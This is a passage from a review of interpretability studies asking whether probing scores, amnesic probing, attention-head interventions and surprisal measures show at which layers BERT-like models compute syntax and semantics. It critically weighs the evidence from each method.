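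*The Grammar of Transformers*, the review that found syntax most prominent in the middle layers, coded layers only for syntax, so it can't establish whether semantics comes later. It also advises caution about labels such as "middle" and "upper", which refer to different layers in models of different depths. If each model is divided into thirds, the middle third is layers 5 to 8 in BERT-base and layers 17 to 32 in the largest GPT-2, so layer 10 is in BERT-base's upper third but GPT-2's lower third. The labels can also exaggerate small differences within a model. In Fayyaz and colleagues' results for BERT, dependencies peak at layer 8 and coreference at layer 9, so dependencies would count as a middle-layer property and coreference as an upper-layer one.

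## Does a depth score show where the property is computed?

A probe can score highest at a layer that did not compute the property. The layer may have passed on information from below unchanged, which residual connections make easy, or recoded information the model already had into a form the probe can read more easily. The information may also be a by-product that no later layer uses. Scoring layers by local gain helps only with information passed on unchanged. Probe scores can support the first two of the four readings of "found at layer 7", that a property is easiest to read there or first becomes readable there. To show that BERT uses or computes the property there, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

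### Sentences that break the order

Tenney and colleagues traced how the probes' labels for single sentences change through the layers of BERT-base. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the entity label for Toronto changes from a place to an organisation after the semantic-role probes identify it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues interpret this as BERT revising a low-level decision because of a high-level one.

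They looked for ambiguous sentences because most labels are uninteresting (89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0). A sentence qualified if the probes gave at least two of its labels an average probability of 0.7 or less over the layers. The traces therefore show that reversals happen, but not how often.

Reversals could be common without changing the average order. For example, if entities became readable at layer 1 in 70% of sentences and at layer 10 in the other 30%, while semantic roles always became readable at layer 5, the averages would be 3.7 and 5. Entities would come first on average, but semantic roles would come first in 30% of sentences. The old software could not reverse the order, because the program that assigned roles ran only after the earlier programs had finished. An average order can therefore describe BERT's general tendency without showing that one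 step depends on another.

The traces don't show the opposite dependence either. Each task has its own probes, and words such as "playoffs" and "hits" could have changed both labels independently, one a few layers before the other. Testing whether the role caused the revision would require removing the role information and checking whether Toronto's label still changed to a team.

### Removing a property from BERT's vectors

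*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced an experiment that removes a linguistic property from BERT-base's vectors and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. If BERT relies on the property, its predictions should get worse.

To remove a property, they first trained a linear classifier to predict it. For a classifier with a single weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, they then subtracted the part of each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ that lies in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$:

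$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

That classifier can no longer separate the labels, but a new one trained on what is left may still separate them using other information. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the two steps until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. With many labels, each round removes many directions.

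Any damage to the vectors could hurt the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for the top layer when the input included the word that BERT had to predict. The intact model got 94% of words right.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
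|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a by-product. A probe can identify them much more accurately than chance, but removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers.

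Elazar and colleagues also found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.871), and concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate a property's importance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the losses in word accuracy follow exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. They warn that this makes properties hard to compare. After subtracting the loss from random removal, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58, although with six properties that could easily be chance. The phrase-boundary result shows that information a probe can read may go unused, but the table doesn't show how often this happens.

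The removal method is too destructive for some properties. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For dependencies and fine part-of-speech tags, they had to remove more than 760 directions, and removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also uses the labels, and is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

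Mean projection lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% when it removed dependencies, to 65.4% when it removed fine tags and to 86.9% when it removed the 12 coarse tags. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 0.3 points. This is much better evidence that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are smaller than they had seemed. For the coarse tags, accuracy fell by 32 points in the original study, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

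### Part of speech at layer 3 or layer 11

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. When they masked the word that BERT had to predict, removing part of speech hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing entities hurt them most at layer 4, removing the ends of phrases at layer 6, and removing the starts of phrases at layers 5 and 7. Part of speech comes first, as in the pipeline, but entities come before phrases instead of after them.

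In the same setting, a probe could read part of speech accurately only near the top of the model. BERT therefore depended on this information at a layer where the probe had trouble reading it. This is a serious problem for treating the peak layer as the place where a property matters.

When the word was visible, the biggest losses for part of speech and entities both came at layer 11 (41.0 and 31.1 points). Elazar and colleagues see the late result for part of speech as conflicting with the pipeline order. But the peak may be late partly because later layers can repair some of the damage, and they have less opportunity to do so when the removal is near the top. After removal from any of the first seven layers, probes for part of speech on the layers above fell 5.7 to 12.7 points short of their normal accuracy, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points after removal from higher layers.

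With masked words, BERT recovered much less after early removal. After removal from layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. The masked results probably matter more for the pipeline order, since BERT's training mostly consisted of filling in blanks. But they come from one experiment, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the layer-by-layer part with their gentler methods.

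Amnesic probing can support the third reading, that BERT uses a property at a layer. Elazar and colleagues also write that it reveals which layers are responsible for processing the property, but that doesn't follow. If layer 2 computes a word's part of speech and layer 8 is the first to use it, removing it anywhere from layer 2 to layer 7 will harm the model's predictions, even though layers 3 to 7 only pass it along. The experiments also leave out semantic roles and coreference, so they can't test the later steps of the pipeline.

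### Following number from noun to verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues came closer to showing what particular layers do. They gave BERT-base sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", with "goes" masked, and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To get this right, BERT has to move the information that "boy" is singular to the masked position.

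Linear probes could recover nearly all the information about grammatical number from nouns and visible verbs at every layer, so a depth score would be very little help in finding where BERT uses it. Lasri and colleagues learned more by removing the information. Removing number from the noun should harm BERT's choice of verb only if the noun has not yet passed it on. They found that this transfer happens between layers 3 and 8, and that most of the information travels through other words in the sentence. They also found that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, so the information changes form on the way.

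This is about as close as any of these methods comes to supporting the fourth reading, that a layer computes something. But moving a noun's number to the verb isn't the same as computing it, and number is an unusually simple property with only two values.

A part of the model can also look like where a computation happens without being necessary for it. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed" and compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made" as the next word. They scored the result on a scale from 0, where the model behaves as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if "flower" were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly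 treated "flower" as the subject.

Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too many to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, based on all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, which does support that conclusion. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information is available elsewhere in the network, or that the subject heads mattered more earlier in training. They tested only 48 sentences, in a model that processes text from left to right.

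Other recent intervention studies also find that the layers where a property can be read can differ from the layers where the model uses it. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) copied vectors from one run of a model into another. Its probes detected syntactic effects across many layers, but the effects of copying were concentrated near a single layer. However, the study reports the copying results only for the layer where the probes' effect was strongest and the layers immediately next to it, so its summary omits any effects of copying at more distant layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch in image models that count objects.

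### Unusual vectors in unusual sentences

Some evidence for the pipeline order comes from methods that use no linguistic labels for training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured at which layer a model's vectors become unusual when a sentence contains a mistake. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors at each layer. The surprisal of a new token is then the negative log probability of its vector:

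$$G_i = -\log p\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_\ell\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ is the average vector at layer $\ell$, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_\ell$ describes how the vectors spread around it. Li and colleagues added up the surprisal of all tokens in each sentence and compared normal sentences with their anomalous pairs. Their surprisal gap is the average difference within the pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the anomalous sentences score 12 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 6, the gap is 2.

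The table shows the results for RoBERTa on 12 sets of sentence pairs.

| Anomaly | Example | Sets | Layers with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic (wrong form of a word) | "The cats won't eating the food" | 3 | From layer 3 or 4 |
| Semantic (verb and noun don't fit) | "The cats won't bake the food" | 5 | From about layer 9, with one exception |
| Commonsense (implausible) | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | 4 | None |

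This fits the idea that grammar comes before meaning. The Gaussian can't have learned the tasks, because it never received labels. The exception was a set of sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", which counted as semantic but produced a gap in the early layers. Li and colleagues therefore allow that the real division may not be between syntax and semantics. The distance between the clashing words is one possible explanation, since a wrong word form often clashes with a word right next to it.

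In BERT and XLNet, only the morphosyntactic anomalies produced a gap, so the support for an order comes from RoBERTa alone. BERT can still detect the other anomalies. When Li and colleagues masked the critical word, BERT gave the normal word a higher probability in 96% of pairs like "eat" and "bake" and 92% of pairs like "defendants" and "sheriffs". With the Gaussian on BERT's best layer, the figures were 68% and 47%. A model can evidently use information that doesn't make its vectors look unusual. The method therefore supports a version of the second reading, the layer where an anomaly first becomes visible, but we can infer very little from a missing gap.

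Li and colleagues also conclude that models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of anomaly. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for such mechanisms in six models that process text from left to right. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At four depths in each model, they switched off the features most active in ungrammatical sentences.

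Switching off a true error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Across 78 combinations of 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one result met all three criteria with statistical significance. The autoencoders may have missed the right features, but for now an unusual vector is poor evidence of a dedicated error detector.

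### Predicting masked words from every layer

Aoyama and Schneider used BERT's own output step instead of a probe and found that the expected layer was lower for a masked word's part of speech than for the exact word. The share of predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word peaked around layers 5 and 6, then fell as BERT predicted more words correctly.

Part of this order follows from the task itself. A correct word nearly always has the correct part of speech, so the model can hardly get the part of speech right later than the word. The differences between kinds of word are more informative. For exact matches, the expected layer was 2.08 for particles and 3.11 for determiners, but 7.53 for nouns and 8.05 for proper nouns. There are few determiners to choose from, so a little context is often enough to predict the right one.

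Pronouns are an exception, with an expected layer of 6.76 despite being few in number. Object pronouns came later (8.08) than subject pronouns (6.29). For example, one review says that Stephanie's knowledge "made us feel secure in our decision". With "us" masked, BERT's top prediction was "to" at layer 3 and "him" at layer 6, and did not become "us" until layer 11. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that object pronouns may require coreference over longer distances, which would fit with coreference coming late in the pipeline. They consider this inconclusive, partly because "our" is so close to "us" in the example.

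In noun compounds, by contrast, a decision about grammar appears to depend on meaning, as in the Toronto example. When "garage" was masked in "they fixed my garage doors", BERT's predictions at layer 3 included adjectives such as "own" and "new", while at layer 12 they were mostly nouns such as "car" and "garage". Predicting a noun here seems to require the meaning of "doors". Consistent with this, the expected layer for the part of speech of nouns was higher in fixed expressions (4.48) than overall (3.98).

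Because the output step is part of BERT, these results give some evidence about what BERT could predict if it stopped early. They still concern what can be read from a layer's vectors, since in normal operation no middle layer sends its vectors straight to the output step.

### Moving a probe to another layer

Depth scores come from a separate probe trained at each layer, so they can't show whether information changes form between layers. Suppose one number in a word's vector is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars at layer 5, and the reverse at layer 6. Separate probes would get every word right at both layers, but the layer 5 probe would get every word wrong if it were used at layer 6.

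*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, September 2026) tested this kind of transfer with Greek word order. Greek marks subjects and objects by their endings, so "Anna saw the dog" can also begin with the verb. The probes' task was to identify the word order of relative clauses in 128 sentences given to a Greek-English model with 32 layers.

Probes trained on a single layer between about 5 and 19 also worked on most other layers in that range, so the model probably carried the information through these layers in much the same form. But a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together did worse than chance on earlier layers. It classified 99.3% of the verb-first clauses as canonical (subject-first). The signs of the probes' weights also reversed around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order towards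 the canonical form.

The 99.3% is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the same probe also called 98.0% of the canonical clauses canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same answer, which could happen if the general size of the numbers changes with depth. The probe's ranking of the sentences is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the probe's cutoff. On a group of early layers, the probe tended to rank the two word orders the wrong way round.

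The probes used four summary statistics of the vectors (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), so a reversed sign means only that the two word orders have swapped places on those statistics. Even a real reversal wouldn't show that the model turns verb-first clauses into subject-first ones. The study also made no intervention, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information in either form. Testing a probe from one layer on another is still a useful addition to a depth score. If a probe from layer 5 works equally well at layer 9, the model is unlikely to have computed the property at layer 9.

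### Removing whole tokens

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, the other study from September, Liu and colleagues removed strong magnets from fine-tuned copies of BERT by replacing the magnets' vectors with zeros. The table shows how many more points accuracy dropped than when they removed the same number of random tokens.

| Layer | Magnets removed | Extra loss, part-of-speech tagging | Extra loss, sentiment |
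|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repelling | 67.2 | 16.8 |
| 2 | Repelling | 67.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Repelling | 43.0 | 7.8 |
| 10 | Attracting | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| 11 | Attracting | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| 12 | Attracting | 2.8 | 20.8 |

The results for the early layers support the pipeline order quite well, at least for these two tasks. The zeros for tagging at layers 10 and 11 probably mean that those layers had no strong magnets to remove. Liu and colleagues give the intact model's accuracy as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but they probably swapped the two figures, since tagging still scored 94.9% after the removals at those layers.

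They also trained a copy of BERT to find the answer to a question in a passage. From layer 9 upwards, the answer tokens were more strongly repelling than the other tokens, almost without exception at layer 12. But the training directly rewarded the final layer for separating the answer from the rest, so a clear difference there is expected.

These removals can support the third reading for tokens, but not for linguistic properties. Replacing a vector with zeros deletes everything about the token, including which word it is. A tagging model has to label every word and can't easily label a deleted one, whereas a sentiment model can often do without "the". Removing random tokens deletes words too, so the loss of the word itself can't explain the whole difference at layer 1. Function words are probably also good clues to the tags of their neighbours, and BERT would need them early even if it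 computed the tags much later.
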